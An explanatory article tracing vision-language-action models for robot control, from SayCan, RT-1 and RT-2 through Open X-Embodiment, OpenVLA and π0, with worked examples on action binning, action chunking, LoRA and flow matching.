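# Robot control by vision-language-action models: what the systems can do and how they reach open release

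## How a robot is controlled and where language models come in

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers build one by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model. Before then, researchers had mostly trained a separate program for each robot, task and setting, using far less data than language models were trained on. They reason that a model that already connects the word "sink" with pictures of sinks should need fewer robot recordings to learn to put something in one.

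### From camera image to motor command

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a cup in the sink. The arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint and a gripper at the end, usually two fingers that open and close. Each independent way the arm can move is a degree of freedom, and most arms have one per joint. The arm needs six to place the gripper at a chosen point and angle, three for position and three for orientation. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a research system with two such arms. Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so one command to the whole robot is a list of 14 numbers.

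ALOHA has four webcams, one on each wrist, one in front and one above. Sensors in the motors measure the current angle of every joint. The policy is the program or network that turns the images and joint angles into the robot's next movements. When the gripper is still half a metre from the cup, the policy's output might amount to "shoulder two degrees further, elbow one degree back, gripper open". In ALOHA, the output numbers are target positions for the joints, and a small, fast controller inside each motor moves the joint towards its target. Then new images arrive and the loop starts again. Most robots have some version of these low-level controllers. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of manipulation (the handling of objects), describes separate controllers that turn an action into position, velocity, force or torque commands for the joints, whether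 a formula or a neural network produced the action.

The control rate is the number of commands the robot receives per second, in hertz (Hz). ALOHA runs at 50 Hz, or one command every 20 milliseconds. Different parts of one robot often run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that updates its 3D map about twice a second, its planned route ten times and its flight commands 200 times, with motion sensors that may deliver 1,000 readings a second. Large neural networks are hard to use in such a system because they are slow. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, computes about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to figures that Kadam and Parsa collected. The rate at which a model computes is therefore separate from the robot's control rate, and readers need both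 to assess a claim about "real-time control".

Roboticists call a robot's body, with its joints, hands and sensors, an embodiment. The SO-101, a low-cost arm popular with hobbyists, has five joints and one gripper, so it cannot use ALOHA's 14 numbers. A different camera position also causes problems because the same cup then appears elsewhere in the image. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, count a change of body, sensors or command format as an "embodiment gap" that must be bridged before one robot can use experience recorded on another.

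### Separate modules or one learned policy

The older way to build such a system is as a pipeline, with stages that Gammelli and colleagues call see, think and act. A perception module would find the cup in the image and estimate its coordinates. A planning module would compute a path for the arm that avoids the tap and the dish rack, and a control module would follow the path. Engineers write or tune each module and can inspect what passes between them. If the gripper misses the cup, they can check whether the coordinates or the path were wrong. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* credits such methods with predictable behaviour and explicit handling of constraints in well-defined settings, and a factory cell is such a setting.

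Kitchens are harder for this pipeline because errors in early steps carry into later ones. If perception places the cup two centimetres too far left, even a faultless planner will compute a path to the wrong spot. The pipeline's simplified equations also describe physical contact poorly, according to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning from the company Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues make the same point with a small lidded condiment cup. To plan how to open the lid, an engineer would have to model how the cup tips when a finger nudges it and how the plastic bends. A single learned policy that maps camera pixels directly to joint targets can do without that model because it corrects the movement as new images come in.

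The drawback of this flexibility is that a single network provides no coordinates or path to inspect when something goes wrong. The field still uses both approaches. Gammelli and colleagues note that a robot with a learned policy must still perceive, decide and act in some form, and that combining designed and learned parts is often worthwhile in practice.

### Learning from demonstrations

A learned policy needs examples, and most of them come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. With ALOHA, the operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy them joint by joint. The system records images and the joint positions of both pairs of arms 50 times a second. It stores the leaders' positions as the actions to learn because the followers' positions alone don't capture how hard the robot should grip. When the follower's gripper has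 closed on a cup, it can't close any further, but the operator keeps squeezing, and the gap between leader and follower sets the force of the grip.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recordings of human demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network receives the images and joint positions from each recorded moment and outputs an action. The training program compares that action with what the person did and makes small changes to the network's weights to reduce the difference. Nobody has to define success in a formula, and the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues trained policies for tasks such as slotting in a battery, using about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, and report success rates of 80–90%.

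Each of those policies did only one task, however, and training a robot to do many tasks takes a lot of recorded data. According to He and Xu, Google used 13 robots over 17 months to record roughly 130,000 episodes for RT-1, its 2022 model. Hardware has become the smaller obstacle. The parts for ALOHA cost under $20,000, and Cadene and colleagues price a single SO-100 or SO-101 arm at about €225. The hours operators spend recording demonstrations have not fallen in the same way, which is a large part of the appeal of starting from models trained on web data.

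### Why small errors compound

A task like moving a cup takes many decisions in a row. If each of 100 decisions is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per decision, it rises to about 90%. This simplified calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that any mistake ruins the task, but a robot that fumbles a cup can often try again.

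In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the error rate stays the same after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why it may rise. Skilled operators rarely let the gripper drift three centimetres off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Once a small error takes the arm off course, the policy works from images unlike those it trained on, and further errors become more likely. For a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, because a longer task has both more chances for an error and more steps that an error can affect. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, the bound is ten mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors stayed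 isolated.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the learned policy, has an expert supply the right action for the situations the policy reached, adds these examples to the data and trains again. If the expert can recover from a slip within a few steps, mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task. But the method needs a patient expert, and Zhao and colleagues found such corrections slow and unnatural to give through a teleoperation rig. They instead had the policy predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated together.

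Predicting actions in chunks improves performance, though perhaps not for the reason first given. Zhao and colleagues argued that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions, for example from 100 to ten when each chunk has ten actions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on simulated tasks in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* On one set of ten tasks, policies that predicted a single action succeeded 19.8% of the time, and policies that predicted chunks succeeded 88.7% of the time. The researchers then built policies that make a new decision at every step but use an observation from a few steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as the single-action ones, yet they succeeded 86.8% of the time. The researchers argue that an older observation helps because it dates from before the latest errors.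 It also helps a policy reproduce human habits, such as pausing before a grasp, that the current image alone does not explain. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, policies with only the delay succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for chunking. The researchers think chunking has a further benefit here because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several different moments, and so behaves somewhat like an average over several models.

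The drawback is that the robot carries out each chunk of actions without checking it against new images, so if someone moves a cup partway through, the robot may not notice until the next chunk.

### Tokens, transformers and vision-language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. "Put the cup in the sink" is about six tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers it can compute with. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, uses "token" more broadly for any slot in the sequence that the network processes, whether it holds a piece of text, a patch of an image or a robot action. Treating all three as tokens matters for robots because it lets one network handle them.

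Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network with many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant the network computes them to be. The vector for "cup" can therefore take up information from the part of the image that shows the cup. To produce text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

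A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text and answers in text. An image encoder converts the picture into vectors of the same kind as those for words, and the transformer processes both together. Black and colleagues built π0 on PaliGemma, an open VLM with three billion parameters. According to He and Xu, demonstrations supply behaviour, while the VLM supplies visual features and associations between words and things. A VLM can thus connect "sink" with both steel and ceramic basins even if the robot recordings contain only one sink. But it has learned about physical contact, such as gripping a wet cup, only from descriptions. He and Xu also cite studies in which training on robot actions weakened the associations that made the VLM attractive.

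To become a VLA, a VLM needs further training that gives it a way to output movements. Early VLAs output movements as tokens, much like words. π0 instead adds a part with its own weights that produces continuous movements by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise.

### The policy as a formula

Black and colleagues and Kadam and Parsa describe such a policy in nearly the same notation:

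$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad o_t = [I_t^1, \ldots, I_t^n, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here π is the policy (the model name π0 is a separate use of the letter), and t is the current time step. The action a_t is the command for that step, for example a target for every joint and the gripper. A_t is the action chunk, and H is the number of actions in it. π0 uses H = 50, which covers one second on a robot running at 50 Hz. The vertical bar means "given", and o_t is the observation. The observation consists of the images I_t from n cameras (two or three per robot for π0), the instruction ℓ_t as a sequence of language tokens, and the joint state q_t, a list of the current joint angles. The expression is a probability distribution over chunks, and the robot executes one sample from it.

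The policy learns a distribution over movements, even though the robot needs only one, because operators may do the same task in different ways. If half of them passed a bottle on the left and half on the right, a policy that learned the average would drive the gripper into the bottle. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, since Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of such split behaviour in the policies they trained.

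The formula also omits past observations. Kadam and Parsa find that most VLAs use only the current observation, because long histories are slow to process and can teach a policy to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. If someone asks such a robot to put a cup back where it was, the current observation does not include the cup's earlier position.

### Two ways for a language model to move a robot

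A VLA outputs the robot's movements directly. A language model can instead plan the task and call or write programs that move the arm. To move the cup, it might call one routine to locate it, another to grasp it and a third to carry it to given coordinates. These routines run at the control rate, so the model can take seconds to make each choice.

The program that it calls can itself be a learned policy. Kadam and Parsa divide the arrangement into two policies, and the robot draws a sample from each in turn:

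$$z_t \sim \pi_{\text{high}}(I_{0:t}, \ell_t), \qquad \text{then} \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(z_t, I_t, q_t)$$

The sign ∼ means "is drawn from", and the subscript 0:t means all time steps from the start up to now. The high-level policy takes the images so far and the instruction and produces z_t, an intermediate result such as the phrase "grasp the cup" or a path drawn on the image. The low-level policy turns z_t, the current images and the joint state into an action chunk. Here only the high-level policy receives the full instruction and the earlier images, which gives the robot some memory without slowing the fast loop.

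By late 2026, general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon were controlling robot arms through code they wrote themselves, and much smaller models could work an arm through ready-made software. *CaPtain* (2026) tested one of these smaller models on the five-joint SO-101. The researchers trained it further using only episodes from a simulated copy of the arm. With ten trials per task, it completed every pick-and-place trial and stacked objects in eight of ten. With so few trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

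## Planning in words, then actions as tokens, 2022 to mid-2024

In early 2022, a language model could describe how to clean up a spilled drink, but it had no information about the robot that would do the cleaning, so it might suggest using a vacuum cleaner the robot didn't have. Google's robotics researchers first addressed this by having the model choose from a list of skills the robot had already learned. Fifteen months later, they had a single model that output the robot's movements directly. In June 2024, a largely academic team released a model of this kind for anyone to download.

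### Choosing among skills the robot already has

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, call their system SayCan. It ran on a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper in an office kitchen. The robot had a list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", each with a short description and a learned policy to carry it out. For every skill, SayCan computes two numbers. The first comes from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and is the probability of the skill's description as the next step in a plan. The second comes from a value function, a network that learned by trial and error, largely in simulation, to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplies them:

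$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell) \;\propto\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i)$$

Here i is the instruction, s is the current situation, ℓ is the description of the skill, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The product makes sense if we assume that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is at the other end of the kitchen. With made-up numbers, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the value function gives picking one up a 0.05 chance of success and finding one 0.9. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, which gives 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge. With the language model alone, the robot would have tried to pick up a sponge that was out of reach. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every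 skill again from the new position, where the chance of picking up the sponge might be 0.8. This repeats until "done" gets the highest score.

The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from letting go of a can to requests that took ten or more steps. Three people judged each run, and it counted as a success if two of them agreed. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of instructions and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% and completed 60%. Without the value function, it planned correctly for only 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and the room, such as what was already in the gripper. SayCan planned seven of those correctly, and the language model alone planned two.

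SayCan, however, could only use skills on its list, and it got no feedback when one failed. Later planners used two alternatives to scoring a fixed list.

### Programs and images in place of a list

A list of skills such as "pick up the cup" and "put down the cup" can't specify that the cup should go ten centimetres to the left of the plate. In *Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google, a language model writes a short Python program instead of choosing from a list. The prompt contains example commands, each followed by its code, and the model continues the pattern for a new command. To place the cup, the program might call an object detector to get the plate's coordinates, subtract 0.1 metres from one of them and pass the result to a pick-and-place function. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the model writes that function too.

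Engineers still had to supply the detector and the movement functions. The program could react to new sensor readings as it ran, but the language model did not use the outcome to correct its code. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) therefore places this approach at the lowest level of a scale of self-improvement. Later systems repair a program after a failed attempt, store programs that work and compare several candidates.

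The language model in both systems worked from text, so other software had to describe the scene to it. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) removed that step by inserting vectors from camera images and robot sensors among the text tokens, so an input sentence could contain an image in place of a word. The largest version had 562 billion parameters. Driess and colleagues found that knowledge from general image-and-text data carried over to robot planning.

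PaLM-E still planned in text, and separate policies moved the arm. Google's researchers later objected that these policies gained nothing from what the large model had learned on the web. The planner might recognise a toy octopus, but the policy that had to grasp it might never have been trained on an image of one.

### RT-1 and the value of varied recordings

Google had meanwhile been training a model to produce the movements themselves. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) trained one policy on about 130,000 episodes that Google had collected with 13 robots, covering more than 700 instructions. The researchers kept the model, a transformer, to only 35 million parameters so that it could issue about three commands a second. A robot needed that rate to work about as fast as people, who took two to four seconds to carry out the same instructions. The model takes the six latest images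 and the instruction, and outputs seven numbers for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that selects whether to move the arm, move the base or stop.

RT-1 completed 97% of more than 200 instructions from its training data and 76% of 21 new ones, which combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. RT-1 also replaced earlier policies as the source of skills for SayCan. In a kitchen unlike the training rooms, SayCan completed 67% of long tasks with RT-1, compared with 13% with an older skill policy.

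To find out what kind of data mattered, Brohan and colleagues trained further copies on reduced datasets. For one, they capped the number of episodes per task, which left every task but only 51% of the episodes. For another, they removed the quarter of tasks with the fewest episodes, which cut just 3% of the total.

| Training data | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Extra objects in view | New backgrounds |
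|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% |
| All tasks, 51% of episodes | 71% | 52% | 39% | 59% |
| 75% of tasks, 97% of episodes | 86% | 67% | 42% | 53% |

The average across the three kinds of unfamiliar situation fell from 73% to 50% with half the episodes and to 54% with three quarters of the tasks. Cutting tasks removed only 3% of the recordings but did almost as much damage as cutting episodes, which removed 49%, and the researchers concluded that variety matters more than volume. The result supports this per recording removed, but the copy with half the episodes did worse on both familiar and new instructions, so volume clearly mattered too. The tests were also small, with 22 tasks for backgrounds, so a gap of a few points there means little.

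Another experiment tested whether one robot could learn from another's recordings. The researchers added to RT-1's training data 209,000 recordings of a Kuka arm successfully picking objects out of a bin. RT-1's success rate at bin-picking on Google's own robot rose from 22% to 39%, while its success rate on its usual tasks fell by two points. A copy trained only on the Kuka recordings scored zero.

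RT-1 had learned almost entirely from robot recordings, apart from standard components for encoding images and sentences. Its successor started from a full vision-language model.

### RT-2: movements written as text

A vision-language model outputs tokens, so *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents the robot's actions as tokens. Each action is a string of eight whole numbers, such as "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". The first is a flag for ending the task, the next six give the change in the gripper's position and angle, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. In training, the model receives a camera image and a question about which action the robot should take, and it learns to answer with the string. While the model controls a robot, the software restricts its output to valid action tokens. Because the actions are tokens, the network needs no new parts. The researchers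 used two existing Google models, PaLI-X with up to 55 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E.

They also kept training on web data, a practice called co-training, so that the model would not lose its general knowledge while it learned to move an arm. Each training batch mixed robot episodes with captioned pictures and questions about images. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. In unfamiliar situations, the 55-billion-parameter model succeeded 63% of the time with co-training and 52% after training on robot data alone. For the 5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 44% and 42%, so the benefit was clear only in the large model. The smaller model reached 9% when it started without any pretraining on images and text.

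RT-2 did about as well as RT-1 on familiar instructions, with success rates of 91% and 93% for its two versions and 92% for RT-1. It did better with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data, where both versions averaged 62%, about twice RT-1's 32%. With "easy" new objects, such as a banana and a pear, RT-1 succeeded 31% of the time, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 70%, and the PaLM-E version 84%. With "hard" ones, such as an egg separator and a chew toy, the rates were 43%, 62% and 76%, in the same order. PaLM-E's earlier training had included some robot images that may have resembled the test scenes, but not the movements that went with them.

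A separate set of instructions required knowledge that the robot episodes did not contain. For example, the robot had to move a can to a picture of a person with glasses, or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The PaLI-X version succeeded 60% of the time, the PaLM-E version 40% and RT-1 17%. The PaLI-X and PaLM-E versions both did worse on arithmetic, at 25% and 35% respectively.

Web data helped RT-2 choose where to apply its movements, but the movements still came from the robot recordings. Brohan and colleagues saw no sign that it had learned any new motion from web data. It did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding towels.

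The researchers also trained a variant that wrote a short plan before its action. When asked for a drink, it first wrote that it would pick up a can of 7up, then output the eight numbers for the action. One network now did the jobs that SayCan had divided between a planner and a skill policy, although the researchers showed this only through examples.

The 55-billion-parameter model was too large to run on the robot, so it ran on Google's servers and sent commands over the network one to three times a second. The five-billion-parameter version sent about five a second. Later VLAs also started from a pretrained model and often kept the co-training, but many replaced the action tokens.

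### What an action costs in tokens

The token scheme, called action binning, divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and records only which bin the number falls in. For a range from −1 to 1, each bin has a width of 2/256, or about 0.0078. The bin number k for a value x is

$$k = \min\left(255,\ \lfloor 128\,(x+1) \rfloor\right)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Take an action of seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper:

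$$(0.10,\ -0.25,\ 0.50,\ 0.00,\ 0.03,\ -0.80,\ 1.00)$$

For the first number, 128 × 1.10 is 140.8, which gives bin 140. The same calculation for the others gives the seven tokens 140, 96, 192, 128, 131, 25 and 255. To move the arm, the software converts each bin back to the value at its centre. Bin 140 becomes 0.0977, an error of 0.0023, and the error is never more than half a bin, or about 0.0039. If the range from −1 to 1 stands for five centimetres in either direction, one bin is 0.4 millimetres wide, which is fine enough for putting a cup in a sink.

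The number of tokens is a bigger problem. A two-armed robot with 14 joints, counting each gripper as one, needs 14 tokens per command. At 50 commands a second, that makes 700 tokens a second, which a language model normally generates one after another. OpenVLA needs only about 42 tokens a second, for roughly six actions of seven numbers each. Kadam and Parsa list slow generation and trouble with fast, dexterous movement as the main weaknesses of binning. From late 2024, developers turned to compressed tokens and to separate parts that generate continuous movements.

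### Pooling a million episodes

RT-2 benefited from web data, but its robot data still came from one type of robot in one company's kitchens. In October 2023, a collaboration of 21 institutions published a shared collection of robot data, described in *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023). It combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and held over a million episodes from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. Most of the skills were forms of picking and placing.

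To train one model on such mixed data, the researchers chose one camera view per dataset and converted every action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. But the numbers still represented positions in some datasets and velocities in others, and the x direction could differ between laboratories. The same seven numbers could therefore move two robots quite differently, and the model had to infer from the images which robot it was controlling.

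O'Neill and colleagues trained versions of both Google models on data from nine types of arm and called them RT-1-X and RT-2-X. They report that adding data from other robots improved results on several of the arms, which fits the earlier Kuka experiment. The dataset was open to everyone, but RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters, was closed. Outside researchers could at best send it images through Google's interface and could not train it further. According to Kadam and Parsa, the dataset became a common starting point for academic models, while most companies train mainly on their own data.

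### Octo and OpenVLA

Two open models built on the collection followed in the spring of 2024. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained one of them, Octo, on 800,000 of the episodes. Octo is a transformer with only 93 million parameters, and it does not start from a vision-language model. Instead of action tokens, it uses a diffusion head, which refines random numbers into a continuous action over several steps. Ghosh and colleagues meant Octo as a starting point for other laboratories and adapted it to new sensors and command formats in tests on nine robot setups.

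*OpenVLA* (2024), from Stanford, Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and others, came eleven months after RT-2 and followed its method more closely. The model combines Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, with two image encoders. SigLIP is good at relating pictures to words, and DINOv2 captures more spatial detail. Training on 970,000 episodes took two weeks on 64 data-centre graphics processors.

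OpenVLA uses 256 bins, as RT-2 did, and assigns them to the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Unlike RT-2's, its bins cover only the span from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme values don't widen them. If nearly all values lie between −1 and 1 but one faulty recording contains a 10 and another a −10, bins covering the full range would be ten times as wide as bins covering only −1 to 1.

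Google gave the team access to RT-2-X, its closed model, for the comparison. The team tested four models on two robots, giving every model the same tasks and starting positions. On a small arm called WidowX, every model attempted 17 tasks ten times each, and some tasks allowed half a point for partial success. On Google's robot, every model attempted 12 tasks five times each.

| Model | Parameters | WidowX, 170 attempts | Google robot, 60 attempts |
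|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 35 million | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| Octo | 93 million | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | 50.6% | 78.3% |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 70.6% | 85.0% |

Both models that started from a vision-language model did far better than the two that did not. The paper's headline figure is OpenVLA's 16.5-percentage-point lead over RT-2-X, but this average depends mostly on the WidowX robot, where OpenVLA led by 20 points and which accounts for 170 of the 230 attempts. On the Google robot, OpenVLA succeeded 51 times and RT-2-X 47 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

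Some of the WidowX gaps were very wide. OpenVLA put a cup in a sink in seven of ten attempts, and RT-2-X never did. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, RT-2-X led by one point out of 40, which *OpenVLA* attributes to RT-2-X's larger web data and to co-training, a step left out of OpenVLA's training.

The comparison shows that a small open model with better data could match or beat the best closed model of the previous year on these tasks. It does not show that model size hardly matters, because OpenVLA trained on nearly three times as many robot episodes as RT-2-X, and its developers had cleaned the data more carefully, for example by removing actions in which the WidowX did not move. When Google held the data constant in its own tests of RT-2, the larger model did better.

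### Fitting the model to a new robot and a smaller computer

A laboratory with a different arm needs to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on recordings from that laboratory. The OpenVLA team did this for a Franka arm, a common research robot, with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. On six tabletop tasks, OpenVLA averaged 67% success, compared with 43% for Octo and 49% for Diffusion Policy, a method that learns each task from scratch. But Diffusion Policy was better at narrow tasks with a single instruction. Under familiar conditions, it poured corn into a pot in all ten attempts, while OpenVLA succeeded in five.

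Full fine-tuning adjusts all seven billion weights, and for this the team used eight data-centre processors for 5 to 15 hours per task. Low-rank fine-tuning, known as LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, so the correction needs only about 262,000 weights. This works if two such narrow matrices can express the change that a new task requires, as they apparently could for OpenVLA. Low-rank fine-tuning trained 1.4% as many weights as full fine-tuning, and its success rate over 33 attempts was 68%, compared with 70% for full fine-tuning. With so few attempts, the test could have missed a real difference of ten points. Low-rank fine-tuning took 10 to 15 hours on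 one data-centre processor, but it still needed about 60 gigabytes of memory, more than twice what a top consumer card had at the time.

Quantisation reduces the memory needed to run a trained model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels, much as binning does with an action. A slightly simpler version of OpenVLA used 16.8 gigabytes with 16 bits per weight and succeeded in 71% of 80 attempts. With four bits, it used 7 gigabytes and succeeded in 72%.

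The eight-bit version reached only 58%. Its predictions on recorded data were about as accurate as those of the other versions, but the extra conversion steps slowed it to 1.2 actions a second on the team's graphics card, compared with three for the four-bit version. The WidowX recordings came from a robot that received five commands a second, and the researchers think the eight-bit version's slower pace changed how the arm moved.

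OpenVLA was also too slow for two-armed robots such as ALOHA, which take 50 commands a second. It took in a single image, received no joint angles and predicted one action at a time. The researchers suggested predicting actions in chunks to make it faster. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) later replaced OpenVLA's action tokens with continuous values in a version called OpenVLA-OFT.

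## Fast and smooth motion, late 2024 to 2025

Folding a shirt with two arms takes many small, coordinated movements, and the token-based models of 2023 and early 2024 were too slow to produce them. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds to generate a single seven-token action on a data-centre processor. At that rate, the 700 tokens for one second of two-armed motion at 50 Hz would take about 33 seconds. In October 2024, Physical Intelligence presented π0, which computes one second of such motion in 73 milliseconds.

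### Why binned tokens fail at high control rates

Running the robot at a lower control rate reduces the number of tokens but makes precise work harder. Zhao and colleagues asked six people to teleoperate ALOHA to thread a zip tie and separate two plastic cups. They needed 62% more time at 5 Hz than at 50 Hz.

Binned tokens are also hard to learn from at high rates, so faster computers alone would not have solved the problem. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four points. They kept the curves the same but varied the number of steps describing each one from 25 to 800. The model predicted the curves well when there were few steps, but with many it ended up repeating the first value. When a joint barely moves in 20 milliseconds, its next token is nearly always the same as the last, so a model can predict most tokens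 correctly without learning where the arm should go. In the paper's robot tests, policies trained on binned tokens made no progress on folding shirts at 50 Hz or clearing a table at 20 Hz.

### Chunks and the trouble with averages

Two methods from the spring of 2023 had laid the groundwork by predicting chunks of actions as continuous numbers instead of tokens. One is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), the policy that Zhao and colleagues built for ALOHA. It has about 80 million parameters and computes a chunk in 10 milliseconds. On two simulated tasks, its average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions. The rate fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, which left the robot few chances to react.

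A network that outputs continuous numbers directly can steer the gripper into the bottle from the earlier example, which half the operators pass on the left and half on the right. If they keep 10 centimetres away from it and training minimises the squared error, the two possible predictions compare as follows:

$$\text{centre: } \tfrac12(10^2) + \tfrac12(10^2) = 100, \qquad \text{left: } \tfrac12(0^2) + \tfrac12(20^2) = 200$$

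Training therefore pushes the predicted movement towards the centre, where the bottle is. Token models avoid this by giving each bin a probability and then selecting one, but they are slow. The field needed a model that could also select between movements but produce a whole chunk quickly.

ACT handles differences between demonstrations with a "style variable". During training, an extra network compresses each demonstrated chunk into a few numbers, which the policy uses to account for differences in style. When the robot runs, the software sets these numbers to zero so that the policy follows one consistent style. Without the style variable, success on the simulated tasks fell from 35.3% to 2% when the demonstrations came from people. Removing it made almost no difference when they came from a script that always acted the same way.

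*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that generates a sequence of actions by refining random numbers, as Octo later did, and different starting numbers can lead to different movements. In one test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place and could go round it on either side. The policy used both routes about equally often and kept to one route within each attempt. On a real arm, it succeeded in 95% of 20 attempts, while the better of two older methods reached 20%. Across 15 tasks, it improved on the best earlier method by an average of 46.9% in relative terms.

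### Inside π0

π0 joins a generative action model of this kind to the open VLM PaliGemma. Black and colleagues added an action expert, a second set of about 300 million weights that starts out untrained. Both sets belong to one transformer. PaliGemma's weights process the camera images and the instruction, and the expert's weights process the joint angles and the 50 actions of the chunk. The two sets exchange information only through attention.

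The model computes the actions from the images, the instruction and the joint angles, but the actions do not affect how it processes the image and text tokens. PaliGemma therefore receives the same kinds of input as in its original training. This design also saves time, because the software can process the observation once and reuse the result while the much smaller expert refines the actions ten times. On a consumer graphics card, encoding three images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the observation takes 32, and all ten refinements take 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds.

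The company recorded about 10,000 hours of demonstrations with seven robot set-ups. The demonstrations cover 68 broadly defined tasks. Clearing a table, for example, counts as one task, whatever is on it. Two-armed robots supplied 88% of the company's recorded time steps. Public datasets such as Open X-Embodiment made up 9.1% of the training mixture. Some tasks, especially laundry folding, had far more data than others, so the researchers weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of training examples. A combination with 100 times as much data therefore counted only about seven times as much. Every action has 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot, with zeros in the places smaller robots don't use.

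Pretraining used the whole mixture, including lower-quality demonstrations. Task training, which the researchers call post-training, then used carefully chosen demonstrations of a single task, from 5 hours for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. The researchers reason that the varied pretraining data include examples of recovering from mistakes, which skilled demonstrations mostly lack, while the chosen demonstrations show how to work efficiently.

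### Flow matching with one number

To train the action expert, the software takes a recorded chunk A and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Here τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the recorded action. It measures progress in removing the noise and has nothing to do with time on the robot. The straight path from ε to A has the constant velocity A − ε, and the network v, with weights θ, learns to predict this velocity from the noisy chunk and the observation o:

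$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over training examples, noise and values of τ. π0's training picks low values of τ, with much noise, more often than high ones, because the researchers expected those predictions to be harder. To generate a chunk, the software starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

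$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Black and colleagues print the training target as ε − A, but it has to be A − ε because their sampling rule adds the velocity.

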